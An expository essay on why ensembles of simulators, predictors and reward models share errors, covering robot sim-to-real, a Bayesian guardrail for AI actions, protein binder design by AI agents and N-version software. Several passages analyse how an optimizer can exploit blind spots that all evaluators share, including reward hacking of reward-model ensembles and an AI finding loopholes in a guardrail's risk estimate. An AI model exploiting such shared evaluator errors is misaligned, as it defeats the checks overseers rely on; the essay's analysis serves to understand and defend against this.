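Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained controllers for a humanoid robot on three physics engines at once (IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis). Each controller had to copy 14 reference motions, and an attempt failed if the average position error of the robot's body ever exceeded half a metre. Training rewarded good results on all the engines together, which corresponds to the mean rule. They then tested the controllers on a fourth engine, MuJoCo, which they had not used in training. The table gives success rates in per cent.

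| Engines used in training | Test on IsaacGym | Test on IsaacSim | Test on MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100.0 | 32.1 | 50.0 |
| IsaacSim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 3.6 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 12.1 |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| All three | 92.9 | 100.0 | 56.4 |

Controllers trained on IsaacGym or IsaacSim alone nearly always succeeded on that engine but often failed on others. Training on all three engines gave the best result on MuJoCo. Lei and colleagues highlight a 52.8% improvement over training on IsaacSim alone, measured in percentage points from the weakest result, 3.6%. The improvement over training on IsaacGym alone was only 6.4 points.

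The choice of engines mattered more than their number. Adding IsaacSim to Genesis slightly lowered success on MuJoCo, from 12.1% to 10.0%. On IsaacGym, the same pair reached 40.0%, compared with 14.3% and 4.3% for the two engines separately. Adding a simulator seems to help when it covers something that the others get wrong and that matters in the test.

Lei and colleagues also compared varying the engine with varying the constants, although only on one motion. Controllers trained on IsaacGym or IsaacSim with randomized constants succeeded in 10% of attempts on MuJoCo. Training on both engines also gave 10%, while training on all three, including MuJoCo, gave 100%. Training on the engines one after another worked less well than training on them together, because the controllers partly lost what they had learned on the earlier engines.

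Lei and colleagues also ran controllers on a real Unitree G1 robot and report that all of them worked without further training. They give no success rates and no comparison with controllers from a single engine. They had also randomized the constants for these controllers, so the trials do not show how much the extra engines contributed.

### When a mixture is closer to reality

Lei and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why several engines should be better than one. They define a simulator's gap as the largest difference, over all the controllers under consideration, between the expected score in simulation and the expected score in reality. They then show that

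gap ≤ C · Δ

Here Δ is the largest distance, over all situations and actions, between what the simulator predicts will happen next and what actually happens. The constant C depends on how much future rewards count and how sharply the achievable score changes from one situation to another. A mixture of simulators draws each prediction from one of them, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. According to the theorem, the mixture's gap is no larger than that of the best single simulator.

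The theorem is stated without conditions, but its proof assumes that some mixture has a smaller Δ than every single simulator. This can hold, for example, if one engine predicts foot positions perfectly on hard floors but is 10 mm off on carpet, and the reverse is true of another. Each engine then has a Δ of 10 mm. A mixture that uses each engine half the time is off by an average of 5 mm on either floor, so its Δ is 5 mm.

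The assumption fails when the engines share a blind spot. Suppose both engines also ignore slipping on wet floors, where the real foot slides 10 mm. Both predictions are then off by 10 mm in the same direction, and so is every mixture of them. Every mixture therefore has a Δ of at least 10 mm, which is no better than either engine alone.

Some evidence suggests that physics engines share weaknesses. According to a review by Muratore and colleagues, Collins and colleagues compared five engines with measurements of a real robot arm setup. They concluded that the engines accurately modelled the robot's own motion but not its dynamic interactions with objects. Mixing such engines may not help much with those interactions.

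The theorem also assumes a different setup from PolySim's. Its proof uses the best possible mixture of engines, which nobody can identify without measurements from the real robot. That mixture can switch engines at every time step, whereas PolySim runs each simulated robot in a single engine. The success rates on MuJoCo are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

### A cautious bound over plausible theories

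*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of the worst-case rule to AI safety. An AI system proposes an action, and a separate program called a guardrail blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. The guardrail has a list of theories about how the world works, and each theory acts as a simulator that predicts the probability of harm.

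They illustrate the problem with a committee whose members all hold theories that fit the available data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the guardrail averages the members' predictions, the majority can outvote the member who correctly predicts harm. If it uses the highest predicted probability of harm, it cannot underestimate the true probability, because the highest prediction is at least as high as the correct member's.

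Always following the most pessimistic member would block far too much, so Bengio and colleagues first remove implausible theories:

1. Use the data and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each theory, and rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Use the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

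Suppose the true theory had probability p before the guardrail received any data. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ · p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the risk, however long it runs. The result holds even if the data are not drawn independently, which matters because an AI system's own actions affect what it observes.

The guardrail was tested on a game with ten actions, in which a reward above a certain threshold triggered an explosion and ended the game. There were 1,024 equally probable theories at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost all actions, which prevented most explosions but also most of the reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Values in between gave results similar to averaging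 the theories' predictions.

Bengio and colleagues' guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list with a probability above zero, though every other theory on the list can disagree with it. PolySim's theorem makes a similar assumption, that reality is closer to some mixture of the simulators than to any one of them, but it doesn't require any simulator to be right.

In practice, the cautious bound works for a particular action as long as one remaining theory predicts at least as much harm as there really is, even if that theory is wrong about other things. In a blind spot, no remaining theory does this. More data may not help, because the probabilities then concentrate on the theories that fit the data best, and these can all miss a danger absent from the data.

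### Why a simulator in the loop stops being a check

Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that the AI system proposing the actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. Any ensemble has this problem if the optimizer receives its combined score. The ensemble then acts as a single simulator with its own errors, and it is subject to the optimizer's curse like any other.

Suppose three simulators each wrongly pass one bad design in 100, and their mistakes are independent. A bad design picked at random then has a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three, so passing all three is strong evidence that a design is good. But if an optimizer tries ten million bad designs and keeps those that pass, it will keep about ten. Running the same simulators again would not show that these ten are bad, because they have already passed all three.

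A fourth simulator that the optimizer has never used, called a held-out simulator, can still expose these bad designs. If it also wrongly passes one bad design in 100, independently of the other simulators, it has about a 90% chance of rejecting all ten.

*A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (Ghosh and Nachman, 2021) gives a quantitative example from particle physics. When protons collide, quarks and gluons turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. Physicists simulate this process with programs such as Pythia and Herwig, which use different models because nobody can calculate it from first principles. Physicists often use the difference between the two programs' predictions to estimate how uncertain those predictions are.

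Ghosh and Nachman trained a neural network on Pythia's simulations to distinguish jets that come from W bosons from ordinary jets. When they set it to accept 10% of the W jets, its rejection of ordinary jets differed by about 40% between Pythia's simulations and Herwig's.

They then trained another version of the network to be insensitive to the choice of program. A second neural network, the adversary, was trained to identify from the classifier's output whether a jet came from Pythia or Herwig, and the classifier was penalized whenever the adversary succeeded. The uncertainty estimated from the difference between Pythia and Herwig halved, to about 20%. But the difference between Pythia and a third program, Sherpa, which was not used to train either network, hardly changed. The new classifier was also worse overall at telling the jets apart.

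Physicists often simplify a calculation by leaving out its smaller terms, then estimate the resulting error by varying a quantity called the factorization scale. Ghosh and Nachman trained a classifier to be insensitive to this quantity, which cut the estimated error by half or more, but the actual difference from a more complete calculation stayed about the same or grew.

Training for agreement had therefore removed the evidence of a problem without solving it. If only Pythia and Herwig had been available, which Ghosh and Nachman say is common, nobody would have noticed. Adding Sherpa to the training would not have solved the problem for good, because the training would still have left out some other variation.

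Engineers with four simulators must therefore choose between using all four in the search and keeping one back for testing. Using all four may lead to better designs, just as adding engines to the training improved the controllers for Lei and colleagues' robot. But they could measure how well the controllers worked outside those engines only because they had kept MuJoCo out of the training.

A held-out simulator also loses its value with repeated use. Suppose an engineer discards each design that the held-out simulator rejects and generates another with the optimizer. If all the designs are bad and the simulator wrongly passes one in 100, the engineer will accept a bad design after 100 tries on average. The held-out simulator has become part of the search because the engineer uses its results to choose a design, even though the optimizer never receives its scores.

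### Protein binders and laboratory results

Protein design shows how these methods perform against physical tests, because laboratories have tested thousands of designs that simulators had scored. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, for example to block a virus from entering a cell. Designers score candidate binders with learned simulators called structure predictors, such as AlphaFold2. A predictor takes the amino-acid sequences of the binder and the target, predicts the shape they form together, and gives a confidence score for that shape. Designers treat high confidence as a sign that the two proteins will bind, although the score doesn't measure binding.

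BindCraft, which Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, uses AlphaFold2 as a predictor within its search. It adjusts each candidate over hundreds of steps to raise AlphaFold2's confidence, and discards candidates whose confidence scores are too low. Tamarind Bio, a company that offers the program, reports in its *Bindcraft* documentation that researchers tested designs for 12 targets, and between 10% and 100% of the designs bound, depending on the target. For some other targets, the program never finds a design that passes its own filters.

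Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn in *ProtDBench* that a search of this kind may also exploit the predictor by finding sequences that score highly but make no biological sense. Checking the designs with a different predictor does not fully solve this, because a predictor from a similar family of models may make the same mistake and overrate the designs.

### How well agreement forecasts binding

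*Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (Overath et al., 2025) collected 3,766 designs that laboratories had tested against 15 targets, and ran four structure-prediction programs on all of them. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) used 3,532 of these designs to compare individual predictors with an ensemble. Of those 3,532 designs, 391 (11%) had bound their targets.

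The measure was average precision. For each design that really binds, it takes the share of binders among that design and all those ranked above it, then averages these shares. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the share of all designs that bind. AlphaFold3, the best of the predictors that Overath and colleagues had highlighted, reached 0.55. The newer ESMFold2 and ESMFold2-Fast reached 0.61 and 0.62. Ranking designs by their average score from these two and a third predictor, Protenix v2, gave 0.66.

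The mean rule helped, but it beat the best single predictor by only 0.04. One reason may be that two of the three predictors are versions of the same model.

Requiring predictors to agree can reject designs that bind. Liu and colleagues tested several predictors on an older set of designs from a physics-based method. Nobody had filtered these designs with AlphaFold before the laboratory tests, so the results include binders that such a filter would have rejected. For each predictor, they kept the 1% of designs with the best scores. Different predictors found largely different binders, and the share of binders found fell sharply as more predictors had to agree. Requiring all of them to agree would have rejected most of the binders that at least one predictor had found.

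Even a design whose predicted shape matches the intended one can fail. A common filter accepts a design only if AlphaFold3 is confident and predicts nearly the same shape the designer intended. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, which introduces the design program Genie 3, uses this filter but notes that many accepted designs fail to bind in the laboratory.

### Designs that had passed the simulators

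The results above come from designs produced by other methods. Shanehsazzadeh also tested new designs that AI agents had optimized using the three-predictor ensemble. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, chose where on each target the designs should bind, ran the design programs, improved the candidates and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested them. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, as did 49% of the top-ranked designs.

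After the tests, Shanehsazzadeh ran all the designs through ten predictors. The three that the agents had used in the search reached an average precision of 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. The other seven reached 0.57. This fits the argument for held-out simulators, but the evidence is weak. Seven predictors may do better than three simply because there are more of them. The agents had also removed designs that scored low on the original three, which left less variation for those predictors to rank.

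The ensemble gave little warning of complete failures. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein, bound to it. A known binder attached to the protein in one laboratory's tests, so a faulty sample does not explain the result. The three least successful targets, including this one, had median confidence scores between 0.68 and 0.70. VEGF-A, a human growth factor, had a median of 0.72, and 54 of its 90 designs bound. The designs for maltose-binding protein fell into what this report calls a blind spot of the three predictors.

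Among the 354 binders, confidence was also only weakly correlated with binding strength (rank correlation 0.16).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports binding to five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders, and specialized models then supplied the sequences and selected candidates for laboratory testing. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, only 35 of the 322 designs that passed the computer screening bound (10.9%), including at least one for every target.

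The same report compares this with a 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program. Such comparisons are rough because success depends heavily on the target. In Shanehsazzadeh's tests, the rate ranged from 80% for one target to zero for maltose-binding protein.

### What a different predictor can add

A predictor that was not used in the design can sometimes catch a specific mistake. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes a small antibody designed to bind to a SARS-CoV-2 protein. It attached at the intended place but in the wrong orientation. AlphaFold3, which became available only after the design work, predicted the orientation found in the laboratory when the researchers ran it on the antibody's sequence. Used as a filter, it would have rejected the design because its prediction did not match the intended orientation.

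This is one case, and the researchers examined it after they knew the answer. The check worked because AlphaFold3 was more accurate for antibodies than the filter they had used, a modified version of the predictor RoseTTAFold2. The design would have passed a held-out predictor with the same weakness.

Structure predictors are likely to share such weaknesses because most are trained on the same public archive of measured protein structures, the Protein Data Bank. If the archive has few examples of a certain kind of contact between proteins, they may all predict that kind poorly. Many also have similar internal designs. Protenix, for example, began as a reproduction of AlphaFold3, and Liu and colleagues put it in the same family as Boltz and Chai, which other teams built.

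A check based on different information may reveal more. Liu and colleagues suggest adding scores from physical energy calculations and from simulations of how the atoms move. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* used models trained on natural proteins to predict properties such as floppy regions and a tendency to clump. Across two public sets of tested designs, some of these properties were associated with whether cells could produce a protein and whether it bound, and structural scores alone did not capture them.

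## How much shared error an optimizer can exploit

### Counting the designs that slip through

In the previous section's example, three simulators each wrongly passed one bad design in 100, and about ten of ten million bad designs got past all three. In general, if an optimizer tries N bad designs on J simulators whose mistakes are independent, and each simulator wrongly passes a fraction p of them, the expected number that pass every simulator is

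N · p^J

With a billion bad designs and p = 1%, four simulators let through about 10 on average and five let through 0.1, so five are usually enough to stop them all. A search a thousand times larger would need seven.

A blind spot changes this completely. Suppose every simulator passes the same fraction b of the bad designs. The expected number that get through is then

N · b + N · (1 − b) · p^J

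Adding simulators shrinks only the second term. The table gives approximate numbers for a billion bad designs when b is zero or one in a million.

| Simulators | Designs let through, no blind spot | Designs let through, blind spot of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 10,001,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

Adding simulators beyond the fourth rules out almost no more bad designs. About 1,000 remain, and an optimizer has to find only one. A held-out simulator with the same error would also pass all of them. The expected number falls below one only if the shared error rate, b, is below one in a billion.

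### What averaging removes and what it leaves

When simulators give scores instead of verdicts, the same problem appears as a limit on what averaging can do. As before, each simulator's error for design x is c(x) + u_k(x), the shared error plus its own private error. Let σ² be the variance of one simulator's error across designs, and suppose it is the same for every simulator. Let ρ be the fraction of that variance that comes from the shared error. If the shared and private errors are all uncorrelated with each other, then

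variance of the shared error = ρσ²

variance of each private error = (1 − ρ)σ²

and the errors of any two simulators have correlation ρ. Averaging J scores leaves the shared error as it was and divides the variance of the private part by J. Therefore

variance of the mean error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

With J fully independent simulators, the variance would be σ²/J. The effective number of simulators, J_eff, is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance as the correlated ones in use:

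J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent simulators, J_eff, never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the actual number J becomes. At ρ = 0.4 the limit is 2.5, and nine simulators are equivalent to 2.14 independent ones and a hundred to 2.46. The second simulator adds 0.43 to J_eff, and the tenth adds 0.03.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) study this problem for any set of sources that estimate the same quantity. They call the upper bounds on the precision of dependent sources "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) applies their result to experts with correlated opinions.

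Large private errors can make ρ low even when the shared error is large. For example, adding random noise to every simulator would lower ρ and raise the effective number of simulators without reducing the shared error. The shared error remains after averaging many simulators, and its standard deviation is σ√ρ, so engineers need to know σ as well as ρ.

### How far the best of K designs can mislead

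Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this variance to search. They study programs that score AI-written answers, but their mathematics applies to any set of simulators. An optimizer draws K designs and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, then

expected error of the winner ≤ σ√(2(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J) · ln K)

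where ln is the natural logarithm.

A short calculation explains the formula. If the mean error has variance v, then under the assumption about large errors, a given design's mean error exceeds t with probability at most exp(−t²/2v). Among K designs, the expected number above t is at most K · exp(−t²/2v), which falls to one at t = √(2v · ln K). An error much larger than that is unlikely to occur anywhere in the search. (The full proof bounds the average of the largest error directly.) The argument only adds probabilities, so it also works when similar designs have similar errors.

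For a search through one million designs, the formula gives:

| Simulators | Correlation ρ | Bound on the winner's expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 5.26σ |
| 9 | 0 | 1.75σ |
| 9 | 0.4 | 3.59σ |
| unlimited | 0.4 | 3.32σ |

Nine independent simulators reduce the bound to a third of its original value. If the simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.4, nine simulators still leave more than two thirds of the bound, and no number of them can bring it below 3.32σ.

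Afrin and Shihab also show that, on average, the winner's true performance falls short of that of the best of the K designs by at most twice the amount in the formula. The factor of two allows for errors in both designs' scores, since the winner's can be too high while the best design's is too low.

### How much independence is enough

The formula can be turned round to find how much independence a given search requires. Suppose an engineer wants the bound on the winner's error to be no more than σ, the typical error of a single simulator on a random design. That requires

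ρ + (1 − ρ)/J ≤ 1/(2 · ln K)

For a million designs, the right-hand side is 0.036. The condition then requires at least 28 simulators if they are fully independent, 38 if their correlation ρ is 0.01, 61 if it is 0.02 and 157 if it is 0.03. If ρ is above about 0.036, no number of simulators is enough.

| Designs tried | Bound with one simulator | Independent simulators needed for 1σ | Highest ρ with unlimited simulators |
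|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.72σ | 14 | 0.072 |
| 1 million | 5.26σ | 28 | 0.036 |
| 1 billion | 6.44σ | 42 | 0.024 |
| 1 trillion | 7.43σ | 56 | 0.018 |

The limit on shared error is strict even for small searches, and it tightens slowly as the search grows. Because ρ is a ratio of variances, a limit of 0.036 means that the standard deviation of the shared error must be below 19% of σ. If a simulator's load predictions for brackets are typically off by 5 kilonewtons, the error common to all the simulators must typically be below 1 kilonewton.

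The tolerance of 1σ is a choice, and an engineer who can accept twice as much error needs only a quarter as many independent simulators. The bound is also conservative. For ten designs and one simulator, it is 2.15σ, while Smith and Winkler's calculation gives exactly 1.54σ. Afrin and Shihab checked the bound on artificial data with up to eight simulators and 32 designs, where true performance varied as much as one simulator's errors. The winner's average error was at most 56% of the bound, and the average loss in true performance was at most 12% of its bound. A real search could therefore do well with less independence than the table specifies, though the margin is smaller late in a search, when the remaining designs are nearly equal.

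### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

To use these formulas, an engineer has to know ρ. The obvious approach is to estimate it from how much the simulators disagree, but Afrin and Shihab prove that this cannot work without further information. The proof takes four steps:

1. Start with any true performance q(x) and any errors e_k(x). Simulator k's score is q(x) + e_k(x).
2. Choose any function h(x) that varies from design to design and averages zero.
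3. Imagine a second world in which the true performance is q(x) + h(x) and every simulator's error is e_k(x) − h(x). Each score is now (q + h) + (e_k − h), which is again q + e_k.
4. The two worlds therefore produce identical scores, and so identical disagreements, but their mean errors differ by h(x). Any calculation that uses only the scores must give the same answer in both worlds, so it cannot tell which one is real.

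For example, suppose three simulators score two brackets, in kilonewtons:

| | Bracket R | Bracket T |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 59, 60, 61 | 49, 50, 51 |
| True load in world 1 | 60 | 50 |
| True load in world 2 | 50 | 60 |

In world 1, the simulators are nearly perfect. In world 2, they overrate R by about 10 and underrate T by about 10, so an engineer who trusts them picks the weaker bracket. The simulators agree with each other equally well in both worlds. Loading one bracket until it breaks would show which world the engineer is in.

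Disagreement still carries some information. If D is the average squared distance of the individual scores from their mean, then across designs

average of D = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Adding this disagreement to the variance of the mean error gives exactly σ². Disagreement measures the part of the error that averaging removes, so simulators can disagree a great deal and still have an accurate average.

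The proof does not apply if an engineer assumes something about the form of the shared error, or measures true performance independently of the simulators, for instance with physical tests. But noise in those measurements looks exactly like shared error. If a test rig reads 3 kilonewtons too low for one bracket, all the simulators appear to overrate that bracket by 3 kilonewtons more than they do.

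Afrin and Shihab propose measuring each design in two ways whose errors are independent. The engineer calculates the mean simulator error once with each measurement, then takes the covariance of the two results, which averages out the measurement noise. In their artificial data, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625. As the noise increased, the estimate from one measurement rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

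### An audit on real scores

Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles of reward models, which are learned programs that score AI-written answers. Here, the reward models are analogous to the simulators and the answers to the designs. One test compared single models with panels of two and four. The panel of four, drawn from three model families, had an effective number of about 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.56. However, they measured error against another reward model, whose own mistakes may have made the panel's errors look more alike than they were.

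Another test used school mathematics problems, where a program can check whether the final answer is right. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems, and Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 possible panels from five reward models. They kept 120 problems for the final comparison. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of these problems, but choosing the answer with the highest mean score from all five models gave a correct answer for only 12.

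The ensemble of five models still chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overrated its chosen answers by less. No other way of combining the scores, including taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, was reliably better than the plain mean at finding correct answers.

They then tried to certify the results. The certificate is an upper limit on the winner's error and on the loss in quality, and it holds with 95% probability without assuming normal errors. It uses outside measurements of pairs of answers to the same problem to estimate the variance of the mean error, then adds an allowance for the limited number of pairs. With 80 pairs, the median estimate was 0.017 and the allowance was 0.61. The certificate was therefore valid but uninformative, because the certified loss in quality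 was 1, the largest possible, in all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of answers.

The allowance shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so Afrin and Shihab estimate that reducing it to the size of the variance would take about 100,000 pairs. The number is this high partly because the allowance depends on the range of possible scores rather than the smaller variation in the actual scores. A less cautious method might need fewer pairs, but 100,000 is far more than most engineers could build and test.

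### Errors with heavy tails

The best-of-K formula assumes that very large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer. Afrin and Shihab warn that the formula can be far too optimistic when such errors are more common. Suppose a simulator overrates each design by at least 1 kilonewton, and by more than t kilonewtons with probability 1/t³. The average error is 1.5 kilonewtons and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the formula would give a largest error of about 6 kilonewtons among a million designs. But about one of those designs would have an error above 100 kilonewtons.

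If these errors are private, the rule for combining scores matters a lot. With the mean of three simulators, one huge error can lift a design to the top, and about one design in a million has a mean error above 48. With the worst-case rule, which takes the lowest score, a design's score is inflated only if all three simulators overrate it. The probability of an error above t is then (1/t³)³ = 1/t⁹, and about one design in a million has an error above 4.6. In general, taking the lowest of J scores multiplies the exponent by J.

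If all three simulators share the error, they overrate the same design by the same amount. The exponent stays at 3 and the level at 100, whichever rule the engineer uses.

### When every simulator fails at once

The effective number depends only on correlations between pairs of simulators. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that such correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. In the smallest example, there are three simulators. Each is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, so every pair looks perfectly independent. These figures fit all of the following cases:

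| | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Fully independent | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Often wrong together | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

An engineer who checks the simulators two at a time cannot tell these cases apart. Yet if the designs are all bad, anywhere from none to a quarter of them could pass all three simulators.

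Chen measured the difference on 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 gave a wrong answer to 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. If the models' underlying abilities are assumed to be normally distributed, the correlations between pairs of models predict a rate of only 2.1% to 2.3%. The prediction was exact for two models but fell further short as Chen added more. The formula from the start of this section, which Chen also derives, probably explains the shortfall. All the models fail the same few problems, so the joint failure rate levels off at b as models are added, while the prediction from pairs keeps falling towards zero.

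The rate rests on only seventeen problems, so its 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The prediction is also sensitive to the type of correlation used. An ordinary correlation between right and wrong marks would have given a predicted joint failure rate of 0.16%, but Chen rejects using it as a misuse of the method.

The task's format also affected how often all the models failed together. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer, perhaps by guessing. When Chen removed the answer options and gave the questions to 18 models, all 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions for which every model's answer could be graded. Testing simulators on easy or coarse verdicts could similarly hide errors they share.

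Chen advises measuring joint failure directly, on cases where the truth is known. But finding no joint failures in 130 cases is still consistent with a rate of up to 3%. At that rate, the checks would all miss about 30,000 of a million bad designs, and an optimizer could choose any of them.

### Searches that learn from the scores

An optimizer usually chooses each design using earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to such searches, provided that, whatever the search has found so far, the next design's mean error still averages zero and is no more likely to be large. They warn that repeated training against the same scores can break this condition. A search that moves to unusual designs, as the *WingBench* searches did, can also break it.

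A cruder bound covers any search over a finite number of designs. Each of M designs makes up a fraction 1/M of the set, so if large errors are as rare across the set as the formula assumes, no design can have a mean error above √(2v · ln M). Allowing ten settings for each of the 38 numbers that describe a *WingBench* wing gives 10^38 designs. The bound is then 13.2σ for one simulator, and lowering it to 1σ takes 175 independent simulators. But nobody could check that the assumption holds for errors as rare as one design in 10^38.

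Without that assumption, an unlimited search can reach the largest shared error in the design space. With very many simulators and independent private errors, the mean score approaches the true value q(x) plus the shared error c(x), and the optimizer maximizes that sum. A bracket that carries 45 kilonewtons with a shared error of +20 scores 65, so it beats a correctly scored bracket that carries 60. This is true however rare the first bracket is, as long as the optimizer can find it.

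### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Simulators may not fail independently even if their builders never communicate. Software engineers once hoped that versions of a safety-critical program written by separate teams would fail independently, but *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why separate work does not guarantee this.

Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x. Since θ(x) measures how hard the input is to get right, later authors call it the difficulty. For simulators, x is a bad design and θ(x) is the fraction of possible simulators that would wrongly pass it. If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

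probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the probability that they fail together would be the first term alone. The variance is zero only when every input is equally difficult, so in practice the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this with tossing two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.26, slightly above 0.25, although neither coin affects the other.

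The effect is much larger when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give this example:

| Input | How often it occurs | Fraction of programs that fail on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |

A single program fails on 0.58% of occasions. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of occasions, but they both fail on 0.37%, 110 times as often. The correlation between their failures is 0.64, even though the teams had no contact. By the formula above, no number of such programs would be worth more than 1.6 independent ones.

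Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how shared error affects a majority vote. In one hypothetical case, each program failed on average twice in 10,000 runs, and the goal was a failure rate below one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but under the model seventeen were needed. In another case, more than half of all possible programs failed on certain inputs. Adding programs could not help on those inputs because the majority would be wrong, so the overall failure rate could never fall below five in a million.

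Requiring a unanimous pass is stricter, since a bad design x passes all J simulators only with probability θ(x)^J. That probability approaches zero as J grows unless θ(x) is exactly 1, but it can fall slowly. A bad design that 90% of possible simulators would pass still has a 35% chance of passing ten out of ten.

Simulators can fail together even when their mistakes are unrelated. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes one cause, error masking, in which only some of the quantities a program calculates affect its output, so errors in the others stay hidden. Suppose two simulators predict the load at which a bracket's weakest part breaks, and both sometimes overestimate the strength of its weld. The overestimates are independent, but they matter only when the weld is the weakest part. If that is true of one bracket in 20, both simulators overrate the same bracket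 20 times as often as multiplying their separate failure rates would predict.

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and

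probability that both fail = (average of θ_A) · (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose half of all bad brackets are slender and half are stocky. Simulators built by method A wrongly pass 1.8% of the slender ones and 0.2% of the stocky ones, and the reverse is true of method B. Each simulator wrongly passes 1% of bad brackets overall. Two simulators built separately by method A both pass 164 bad brackets in a million. If they failed independently, they would both pass 100. A method A simulator and a method B simulator would both pass only 36.

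Bishop reports a real case in which two versions of a program for shutting down a nuclear reactor had faults in similar functions. One function could only wrongly output 1 and the other could only wrongly output 0, so the two could never fail at the same time.

Two different methods can still share errors, since both may leave out the same physics. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if the second method is much less reliable than the first, combining the two can also be worse than using the first method twice. When three programs decide by majority vote, mixing methods can increase failures even if the methods are equally reliable on average.

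When five programs must come from three equally good methods, and the system fails only if all five fail, it is in theory best to spread the programs as evenly as possible, with two from each of two methods and one from the third. The theory does not predict how much this will help. Its results are also averages over all the programs that teams might have built, so a particular pair may do much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and concluded that engineers have to measure how often their programs fail together.

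## How independent separately built simulators turn out to be

Littlewood and colleagues concluded that engineers have to measure how often their programs fail together. Software researchers have done this several times, because a program's wrong outputs are easy to count. Physicists have made similar comparisons between simulators that solve the same equations. In both fields, separately built programs share many errors, and how many they share depends on what the builders had in common.

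### The same problem

The best-known measurement comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, took up to 100 radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

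Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different set for each program because a common set would have filtered the same mistakes out of all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

The 27 programs were very reliable. Over a million inputs, six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the blog The Shape of Code. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected under independence, and eight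 failed together on two inputs.

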